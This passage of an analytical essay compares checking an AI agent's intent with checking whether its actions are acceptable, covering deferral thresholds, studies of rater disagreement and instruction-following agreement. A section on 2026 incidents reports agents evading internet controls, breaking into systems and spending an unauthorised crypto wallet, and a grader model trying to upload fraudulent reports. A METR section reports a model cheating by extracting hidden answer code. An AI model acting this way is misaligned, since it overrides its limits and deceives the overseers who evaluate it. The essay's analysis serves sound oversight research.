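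Chang distinguishes parity from ignorance. If you don't know which option is better, she thinks that nothing about the options themselves forbids tossing a coin. If they are on a par, a coin toss is the wrong way to choose. An agent that treated the youth orchestra and the mural as a tie would therefore go wrong, even if the whole town liked the result. (Her claim about ignorance is debatable. Someone who doesn't know which of two medicines is safer should usually find out.)

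A hard choice in Chang's sense is often not a hard case as defined here. Most people would probably accept either grant from the arts fund, so the agent's pick is a clear case even if the options are on a par. With the fraud report, supporters and objectors may each think their side is plainly right, and nobody need think the options are on a par. A system that looked only for parity would stop at the mural decision but might report the fraud to the police without stopping. To rescue premise 5, the system has to detect disagreement between evaluators. Chang's proposal serves another purpose, keeping some choices in human hands even when nobody would object to the machine's pick.

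### From a predicted split to a decision

Take the tutoring program whose 15-year-old user has been skipping meals and doesn't want her parents to know. A system that defers on hard cases might work like this:

1. It lists the actions open to it, including doing nothing for now.
2. For each action, it predicts what share of a chosen panel would find it acceptable. It might predict 45% for telling her parents at once, 30% for saying nothing, and 93% for urging her to see the school nurse.
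3. It compares each prediction with a threshold that the developers set beforehand, such as 90%.
4. If any action passes, it takes the one that best serves its task. Here it would suggest the nurse. If none passes, it defers, and sends a person the facts, the options and the predictions.
5. Later, the developers show a random sample of its decisions to a real panel and correct the predictor.

A system that considers several actions defers less often, because it needs a person only when every option is contested. But an agent that searches through hundreds of plans for one that passes will tend to find plans whose acceptability the predictor overestimates, much as Ann's favourite option partly reflected tastes that Ben didn't share.

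### How much to hand over

A stricter threshold sends more hard cases to people, but also more clear ones. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that could reject an input instead of guessing. The invented figures below are for 10,000 cases, of which 200 are hard. The error rate is the share of hard cases among those the system handles alone.

| Threshold | Handled alone | Hard cases among them | Error rate | Clear cases handed over |
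|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 97% | 120 | 1.2% | 220 |
| 80% | 93% | 70 | 0.8% | 570 |
| 90% | 82% | 30 | 0.4% | 1,630 |
| 95% | 60% | 10 | 0.2% | 3,810 |

The higher the threshold, the more clear cases people receive for each additional hard case caught. Raising it from 80% to 90% catches 40 more hard cases but also sends people 1,060 more clear ones, or about 27 for each additional hard case. Raising it from 90% to 95% sends them 109 clear cases for each one. A perfect predictor would send them only the 200 hard cases.

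The right threshold depends on how harmful two kinds of mistake are. One is treating a hard case as clear. The system then does something that many people condemn, and nobody has the chance to stop it. This mistake is also easy to miss, because a case that never reached a person looks like any other finished task. Only spot checks of cases the system handled alone will reveal it.

When the system treats a clear case as hard, a reviewer loses time, the person who asked for help has to wait, and a stranger may read a private conversation for no good reason. These harms are small in each case but add up quickly. At the 90% threshold, people receive 1,800 cases, which would take 150 hours at five minutes each, and only about one in eleven is hard. Reviewers who see ten obvious cases for every hard one may start approving everything without reading it, including the hard cases.

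Let M be how bad it is for the system to act alone on a hard case, D how bad it is to hand over a clear one, and q the probability that a case is hard. Handing the case over is better when qM > (1 − q)D, that is, when q > D / (M + D). If acting alone on a hard case is 99 times as bad as handing over a clear one, as it might be for the girl who skips meals, the system should hand the case over whenever there is more than a 1% chance that it is hard. The threshold rises to 20% if acting alone is only four times as bad, as it might be for a joke in a letter to a client.

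Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* draws on Chang to argue that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the stakes. This is a plausible account of what makes a choice hard, but a poor rule for deciding what to hand to people. Reviewers who had to read every disputed joke would have less time for cases where more is at stake.

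### Predicting how people will split

This approach depends on the prediction in step 2, and the closest evidence comes mostly from people rating offensive language. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to predict from a text alone how much people's ratings of it would vary. They used three collections of texts that several people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity. Predicted and actual variance had a rank correlation of about 0.3 to 0.45, so the models did noticeably better than chance but made many mistakes.

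The models did worst where a deferral system would need them most. Zhang and Çöltekin measured how far raters fell into opposite camps with an "opposition index":

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

The index is 0 when the raters don't take opposite sides and 1 when half choose each end of the scale. For example, one comment criticised men who insult their girlfriends and quoted the insults. Three of five raters called it inoffensive and two called it offensive, which gives 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. When the true index was close to 1, the models typically predicted about 0.4, which indicated possible disagreement but not an even split.

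The models may predict the population's disagreement better than the correlations suggest, because most items had only about four or five raters, except in the hate-speech collection, which had about eleven. If 10% of the population objects to a comment, five raters will all accept it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a correct prediction of some disagreement would then count as a mistake. Zhang and Çöltekin also note that some disagreement comes from the raters' politics and experience, which no model can infer from the text.

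Large language models don't clearly solve the problem of predicting where people will disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models of various sizes what share of people would apply a given label to a text. The best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.46 for hate speech, but only 0.23 for people's preferences between chatbot responses, a task much closer to judging an AI's conduct. Small models trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55 on hate speech and almost zero on the chatbot responses.

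Training models to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, made their predictions worse on the texts that divided people most. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples to find out why. In 85% of them, the models with this training reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the other models took account of people's different backgrounds. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may do better, but this kind of training has since become more common.

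It may be easier to predict how harmful people will find something than how far they will disagree. In the PluriHarms study, Li and colleagues explained about 27% of the variation in harm ratings from features of the prompts. Prompts that involved self-harm, harm to children or crime got higher ratings. Raters' own traits explained only about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Although these figures concern the ratings rather than how far people disagreed, a system could still use predicted ratings to flag hard cases. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm scale, so a predicted rating in that range is a reason to consider deferring to a person.

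Simple features of a text are less helpful for recognising hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six of them, including hedging language, and found that only length was significantly linked to disagreement among human coders, who disagreed more about longer texts. People who judge an agent by a log of 500 steps may therefore find it harder to agree.

### Whether models hesitate where people do

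Several findings suggest that an AI's own uncertainty is an unreliable guide to where people disagree, so developers may need to build a separate predictor. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models judged the same scenarios repeatedly. The more a model's verdicts varied, the more likely it was to change its verdict when researchers altered the scenario, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for a DeepSeek model. This variation therefore gives some indication of how stable the model's judgment is, but it doesn't show whether people would disagree about the scenario.

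*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* is more encouraging. It found that six models' answers varied more across prompts when human coders had disagreed about the text, though a Mistral model's answers varied less.

Even a model with perfectly calibrated confidence could fail to show that people disagree. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which 60% of people choose one label and 40% choose another. A model asked for the majority label would be correct to give it with total confidence, but its answer would not show that 40% of people chose differently.

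In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people gave the kidney to the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. Training the models on a small set of human decisions made them express indecision more often, though they still didn't match the pattern of human uncertainty. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* prompted models with the values people usually mention when discussing a topic, which improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%. Since information about real people helped in both studies, a deferral system should probably have a predictor trained on people's verdicts instead of relying on the agent to notice its own doubts.

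### Disagreement about what is hard

People may disagree about which cases are hard as well as how to decide them. An evaluator who is certain that an assistant must never inform on its user will think the fraud report is an easy case and wonder why the agent had to ask.

Defenders of deferral can reply that she doesn't have to feel any doubt, as long as she can see that others disagree with her. Whether a given panel splits is a question of fact, and she can expect a split while being sure of her own view, just as a voter can be certain which candidate is better and still expect a close election.

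This reply works only if everyone accepts the panel and the threshold, and people can disagree about both. Homosexuality would be a clear case for a panel drawn only from Ghana or only from Spain, but a hard one for a mixed panel. An agent that helps people write wedding speeches would act differently depending on which panel its developers had used. Those who benefit from delay also have a reason to want a low threshold for calling a case hard. If a tenth of the evaluators can force a deferral, a company that objects to a safety rule needs to persuade only that many.

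Developers could let the system act alone only when several different panels would all find the case clear. This would reduce the dispute but not end it, because somebody would still have to choose the panels. The system would also defer to people more often. With three panels that each split over 5% of cases, it would hand over 5% if they all split over the same cases and 15% if they all split over different ones.

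### No neutral default

An agent that defers, refuses or waits is still making a choice that can favour one side. Suppose the bookkeeping agent discovers that its user is about to move his clients' savings abroad. Asking the user what to do would warn him, and asking his business partner would inform on him. If the agent stops work and says nothing, the clients may lose their money, and if it carries on, it helps him take it. Evaluators who disagree about whether the agent should report him to the police may also disagree about all of these options.

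Keeping AI away from contested decisions has costs too. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, argues that if we never let AI decide where people disagree morally, we give up most of what we could gain from it, including speed and the ability to handle complicated data. She adds that even a system that only gives advice can affect people in morally significant ways. (She also accepts that there are many good reasons not to let AI make every decision.)

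Some ways of waiting are less contested than others. The agent could refuse to process the transfer, keep the records intact, and tell the user that it can't help with this. Many people who would condemn a report to the police might accept that, and so might many who wanted the report. If at least 90% of evaluators would accept it, then refusing is a clear case, even though the question of whether to report remains hard. But refusing also warns the user, which evaluators who care most about the victims may find unacceptable.

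Sometimes there is no time to wait for a person. If the river will flood five farms in 20 minutes and the engineer on call needs 40 minutes to answer, the sluice agent can't leave the decision to her. The developers have to settle beforehand what it should do when nobody responds, which means deciding the hard case themselves, though they have months to consult the farmers first.

### The person who receives the case

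When the agent hands a hard case to a person, people still disagree about it, so the result can depend on who reviews it. If 55% of people would accept the fraud report and the agent sends the case to one randomly chosen reviewer, that reviewer has a 45% chance of siding with the minority. Two users who did the same thing could get opposite results. A majority vote of eleven such reviewers would match the larger group's view only about 63% of the time.

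Reviewers therefore need a method, and Robinson distinguishes three:

- A moral solution applies a theory or principle that doesn't depend on who disagrees. A reviewer might follow a professional code that forbids breaking confidences.
- A compromise solution takes everyone's position into account and looks for a fair result, for example by a vote.
- An epistemic solution treats people's opinions as evidence about what is right. A reviewer who learns that 45% of thoughtful people disagree with her might become less confident and choose a milder action.

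The right kind of method for resolving a non-moral disagreement is usually obvious. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, they need evidence, and if one wants to ski and the other to snorkel, they need a compromise. Robinson thinks moral disagreement is harder because people can also reasonably disagree about which method to use. She suggests choosing a method by considering the moral risks of each.

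Handing a hard case to people can be worthwhile even if it doesn't produce agreement. A reviewer can hear from the people affected, explain her decision and answer for it, and someone who loses can appeal. People often accept a court's decision under these conditions even when they think the judge got it wrong. Separate reviewers are also less likely than a single model to make the same mistake in every case.

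Chang offers a different defence. She argues that someone whose options are on a par can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. The young woman who commits to architecture makes it the right career for her. If Chang is right, handing the young woman the choice does more than move the problem, because her answer partly creates the solution, which a machine's guess would not do.

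That defence works best when the choice belongs to the person who receives it. A chatbot can leave a career decision to its user without reviewers or a panel, and many of the hard questions people bring to chatbots are of this kind. The defence works much less well when the decision affects other people. The user who is about to move his clients' savings can firmly commit himself to not being reported, but his commitment gives his clients no reason to accept that outcome.

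## Whether checking intent is easier

Premise 6 is that judging a clear case takes no more effort than judging intent. Comparing the fraud report with the spelling correction would be an unfair test, because it would set a hard question about values against an easy one about intent. Questions about intent can be hard too. If a manager tells an agent to make her speech more professional and it removes all the jokes, two colleagues who know her well could disagree about whether she wanted that.

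### How far raters agree about what was asked

People rarely disagree about whether a chatbot's response followed a specific instruction. For *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), two experts judged whether 250 responses met a specific constraint, such as a word limit, and their agreement score was 0.94. A language model doing the same job scored 0.82 with one expert and 0.83 with the other. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a lower figure, apparently from an older test, in which experts agreed 85% of the time on whether a response met all of its constraints. The number of constraints may explain much of the gap. If two raters agree on 94% of single constraints, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all of three constraints only 83% of the time (0.94³).

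Professional work is harder to check. In a test called Prof Bench, experts wrote criteria for each task and marked responses against them. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that when people without that expertise marked 367 of the same criteria, their marks matched the experts' only 64.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.281. A small language model, GPT-5 mini, matched the experts 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.455. The non-experts had written criteria for what a good response should contain, but presumably couldn't tell whether a response met them.

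Vague instructions cause a different problem, because the intent itself can be unclear. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared people's ratings of how well responses followed instructions with a language model's ratings. One response to the instruction "Explain a belief" explained what the word "belief" means. People rated it poor and the model rated it good. The researchers found 176 responses with this combination of ratings, and most followed a similar pattern. The instruction could mean explaining the word or explaining a particular belief, and because this was a test, there was presumably no real user who could say which was intended.

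Clearer criteria don't always bring models' judgments closer to people's. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers clarified the criteria that several language models used to grade summaries. The models then agreed more with one another, but no more than before with the people who had graded the same summaries.

Published figures probably also overstate agreement, because researchers tend to merge or remove borderline cases. *Multi-SFT* (2026) merged the top two of its four grades before calculating agreement, because annotators often gave the second-best grade to responses on the border between correct and seriously flawed. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) told its annotators to remove ambiguous comparisons, such as those where both responses broke a constraint but one broke it less badly. As with the MoralChoice scenarios, agreement on the remaining cases is partly a result of the filtering.

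Agreement about values can be just as high when raters have a written standard. For *UDHRBench* (2026), two annotators judged whether 270 answers from language models were aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| What people judged | Whose judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a response met a specific constraint | Two experts | 0.94 |
| Whether a response met a professional criterion | Non-experts compared with experts | 64.0% (kappa 0.281) |
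| Whether an answer was aligned with human rights | Two annotators who wrote the questions | 81.9% (weighted kappa 0.801) |

The tasks, raters and measures all differ, so these figures can't show which kind of judgment is easier. The human rights figure may also overstate how much other raters would agree, because the two annotators had written the questions and probably understood them the same way. Still, the figures for following instructions are far apart, and the human rights figure lies between them. Agreement may depend more on how specific the standard is and whether the rater understands the subject than on whether the question concerns intent or values.

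Some checks combine the two. For *SpecEval* (2025), three raters judged whether each response complied with statements in OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers both following instructions and avoiding harm. The kappas were low, but *SpecEval* attributes this to most responses being compliant, a known problem because kappa can be low even when raters usually agree if most items fall into one category.

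### Missing wishes and competing operators

An instruction can be clear and still leave out something the operator never thought about. Suppose a woman tells an agent to delete the blurred photos on her phone, and it deletes them all, including her only picture of her grandmother's kitchen. She hadn't formed a wish about that picture when she gave the instruction, but most people could guess she would have kept it.

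In other cases, the user may have had no preference either way. She might have said yes if the agent had asked whether to delete a blurred picture of some cupboards, but no if it had described the same picture as her last one of the kitchen. If the picture means little to her and her answer would depend on the wording, evaluators can know everything about her and still disagree about whether the agent did what she wanted.

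An AI may also act for two parties who want different things. A furniture shop might deploy a chatbot to sell its beds, and a customer with a bad back might ask it whether a competitor's mattress would suit her better. She wants an honest comparison, but the shop would prefer the chatbot to discuss only the shop's products. Firms usually state their wishes in a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request.

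Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. All the models were readier to refuse when the prompt put refusing unsafe requests first than when it put answering first. The researchers also varied how clear the prompts were. A vague prompt might only tell the model to prioritise safety, while an explicit one stated when to refuse. Clearer prompts made models refuse more, but did not reliably make them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. (The evidence on the three commercial models, which included GPT-6 Astra, is thin, because each received only about 30 requests.)

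An evaluator who sees only the customer's question therefore can't tell whether the chatbot did what it was supposed to do. A rule that the firm's instructions take priority would settle some of these conflicts, but evaluators would still have to decide whether an instruction to promote the shop's beds was meant to cover questions about back pain. They would also have to decide whether the shop may keep useful information from a customer who thinks the chatbot is there to help her, which is a question about values.

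### Asking the operator

The main difference between checking intent and making a moral judgment is that someone can settle a hard question about intent. If 100 raters split 60 to 40 over what "Explain a belief" means, the operator who wrote it can resolve the dispute in a few seconds. What she wants is a fact about her, so a rater who contradicts her sincere answer is nearly always wrong. No one has that authority over the fraud report, so asking another person when evaluators disagree only adds a vote.

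Developers can also learn something from operators without asking them. OpenAI had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had soured. Conversations with these signs were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. Searching this way takes little effort and helps find conversations to review, but most of those it finds may contain no violation. If 1% of other conversations contained one, about 98% of the soured ones would not. Users can also be happy with a response that harms someone else or contains mistakes they can't see.

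The operator has the final say on what she wants, but she can be wrong about whether she got it. For example, a shopkeeper may want a program that calculates her sales tax correctly. If she can't read code or doesn't know the tax rules, her approval of the program is weak evidence that it does so.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included spotting deception by an AI and deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three were right on 62.5% of the items, and a language model on 65.3%. The researchers chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, and nearly a third of the items were factual questions about different cultures, so these results don't estimate how often operators misjudge ordinary work. But the items had reliable reference answers, so most of the errors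 weren't differences of opinion about values.

When raters could see three candidate answers from a model, the committees' accuracy on items the model had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the drop. If they did, a shopkeeper who asks another AI to check her program may be less likely to notice the errors that the second AI misses.

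Evaluators should judge an agent by what its operator wanted when it acted, even if the operator later changes his mind. Suppose a man tells an agent to buy shares in a small mining company, and the price halves within a week. He now says that he only wanted something safe. He has authority over what he wants today, but the loss gives him a reason to misremember what he wanted when the agent bought the shares. A record of his instruction may be better evidence of that than his word.

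A committee may not have a single intention to report. Suppose a school board votes to have an agent cut the cost of its buses while "protecting the pupils who need them most". Some members meant disabled pupils, and others meant those who live furthest away. The board can vote again, and the result will count as what the board wants, but it may not match what any member originally meant.

A vote can settle what a board wants because what a board wants is largely a matter of what it decides by its own rules. A court or regulator can decide what an AI company must do, but this doesn't settle questions about values in the same way, since people can accept its power to decide and still think it decided wrongly. The distinction is harder to draw for larger operators. If the operator is a whole country, finding out what it wants involves many of the same disagreements as finding out what its people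 consider acceptable.

### Finding out what happened

Both checks require first finding out what the AI did and, often, why. The operator can then say whether she wanted it, and an evaluator can say whether it was acceptable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists information that investigators may need, including logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used. It recommends that developers keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

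When it takes a long time to establish what an agent did, judging the action adds little to the total. Suppose investigators need ten hours to establish the facts. The operator then needs five minutes to say whether she wanted the action, and a panel needs an hour to decide whether it was acceptable. The check on values takes 11 hours in all, about 9% longer than the check on intent. If the facts take only a minute to establish, the check on values takes 61 minutes, compared with six for the check on intent. In a clear case, one evaluator can replace the panel, and the difference largely disappears.

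Checking intent and checking acceptability don't always require the same facts. An employer can tell whether a dismissal letter says what she wanted by reading it. An evaluator judging whether the letter is acceptable may also need to know that the employee is pregnant, because acceptability involves people other than the operator. Sometimes checking intent requires more information. Under Christiano's definition, it requires knowing what the AI was trying to do, which an evaluator who cares mainly about the damage may not need to know.

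### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show that finding out what an AI did can be slow even when judging it is easy. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also traces an outage in early July to the agents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach that month. Anthropic later admitted similar incidents, and both companies have since said that theirs went further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

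Other incidents took much longer to become known. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Its chief executive described the review of the agents' internet use as "extensive and ongoing", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The four most recently added all happened in June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September.

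In one of the June incidents, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, on June 26, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

Nobody seems to have asked a panel about these cases, but few people would defend spending a stranger's money to complete a test. OpenAI had not wanted it either, so evaluators would have rejected the payment whether they were checking its morality or OpenAI's intent, but only once they knew about it.

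The delays may have happened because OpenAI wasn't looking, rather than because the facts were hard to establish. Forlini quotes the company as saying it has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from its evaluations and from reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Some of the delays were in disclosure. After a report revealed that its agents had run a message board on a German wiki, OpenAI said it had considered this similar to behaviour it had already described. It added that the field had no clear standard for reporting such things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

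Checking may not be enough if the checker is unreliable. In the hospital case, an automated grader assessing the agent's research marked some responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

An agent's intent can be harder to establish than its actions. In August, OpenAI reported that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. A model then attacked a real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. If so, the model was trying to do what the testers wanted, and its intent was aligned in Christiano's sense even though nobody wanted the result. Evaluators who weigh intentions heavily might excuse the attack, though most of them would probably have condemned it if the model had known the site was real.

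To learn why a model acted, investigators often read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This reasoning may become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour. Such a decline makes both intent and values harder to check, because evaluators of each rely on this reasoning when they need to know why a model acted.

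### How METR scored cheating

METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, ran into a related problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how many hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts a model as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

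| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

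METR set the tasks, so it has an operator's authority to say that it didn't want the model to copy the answer. But it still has to find the cheating, and every cheat it misses counts as a success. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating across its evaluations, and probably more attempts that failed. METR also has to decide how to estimate the model's ability when it does find cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Leaving the cheating out avoids this assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

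METR took some reassurance from having noticed so much misbehaviour, since this suggests that it would also have noticed worse. It also said that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, an operator who finds nothing wrong with an agent's work cannot easily tell whether the agent behaved well or hid its misbehaviour.

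### Can a model give the verdict?

If finding out the facts is often harder than judging them, a language model might be able to do the judging. Matthew Barnett made a similar claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a post about researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that they had expected two separate problems to be hard. One was specifying human values in a form a computer could use, and the other was making an AI care about them.

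Barnett thought GPT-4 had made the first problem look easier than MIRI had expected. It generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, in words that people could check. He judged that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones "with fidelity approaching an average human". He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as an adequate guide to human values. He thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgment, because MIRI's own examples concerned ordinary judgments, such as preferring that your mother leave a burning building unharmed. He stressed that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cared about any of this.

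MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a very capable AI could predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was making an AI prefer those things, and that better prediction did little to solve that problem. He compared improving prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that this misrepresented him, because he had never said that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people.

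Another commenter pointed out that a program could call GPT-4 and ask what is good, but it could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody thinks would solve much of the alignment problem. Others objected that a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the system so that it had the whole context. Another commenter doubted that better understanding helps by itself. As models learn more about the world, human values become easier to specify, but so do all the goals developers don't want, and an AI might end up with one of those instead.

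Barnett's claim is more relevant to judging AI conduct than to building a safe AI. An evaluator needs to recognise unacceptable conduct, and Yudkowsky grants in his reply that a very capable AI could do so. The evidence since 2023 mostly supports Barnett on clear cases, since models' moral judgments tend to be close to people's where at least 90% of people agree. On hard cases, an average human's verdict has no authority, so a model's verdict doesn't gain any by matching it.

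The reply matters again when a model has to report its verdict, because reporting is an action. A model could recognise that an agent had stolen money and still report that nothing was wrong. The latest incident on OpenAI's list, from October 6, involved a model that the company uses as an automated grader. According to Forlini, the model tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. One incident isn't enough to show how often graders do this, but it shows that a developer can't rely on a model's verdicts just because the model can tell right from wrong.

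### Where the two checks part

Once the facts are known, the checks on intent and values can agree or disagree.

| | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator wanted it** | An agent corrects the spelling in a letter, as its user asked. | An agent writes a tenant a letter that falsely says a court has ordered her to leave, as her landlord asked. |
| **The operator did not want it** | An agent refuses to write that letter. | An agent pays for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. |

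The checks give the same result for the corrected letter and the stolen cryptocurrency, but different results for the other two cases. Harmless mistakes, such as buying apples for someone who prefers oranges, also count as acceptable but unwanted. The fraud report belongs in the bottom row, but evaluators would disagree about which column it belongs in.

If most of an AI's work is both wanted and acceptable, checks on intent and acceptability will agree nearly all the time, but that doesn't make one a safe substitute for the other. In an invented example of 10,000 tasks, 9,600 are wanted and acceptable, 340 are acceptable but unwanted, 40 are wanted but unacceptable, and 20 are neither. The two checks agree on 96.2% of the tasks, yet the check on intent would pass 40 of the 60 unacceptable ones.

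The operator's authority doesn't help with those 40. If asked whether the agent did what he wanted, the landlord can honestly say yes. The tenant would object, but checking intent doesn't involve asking her.
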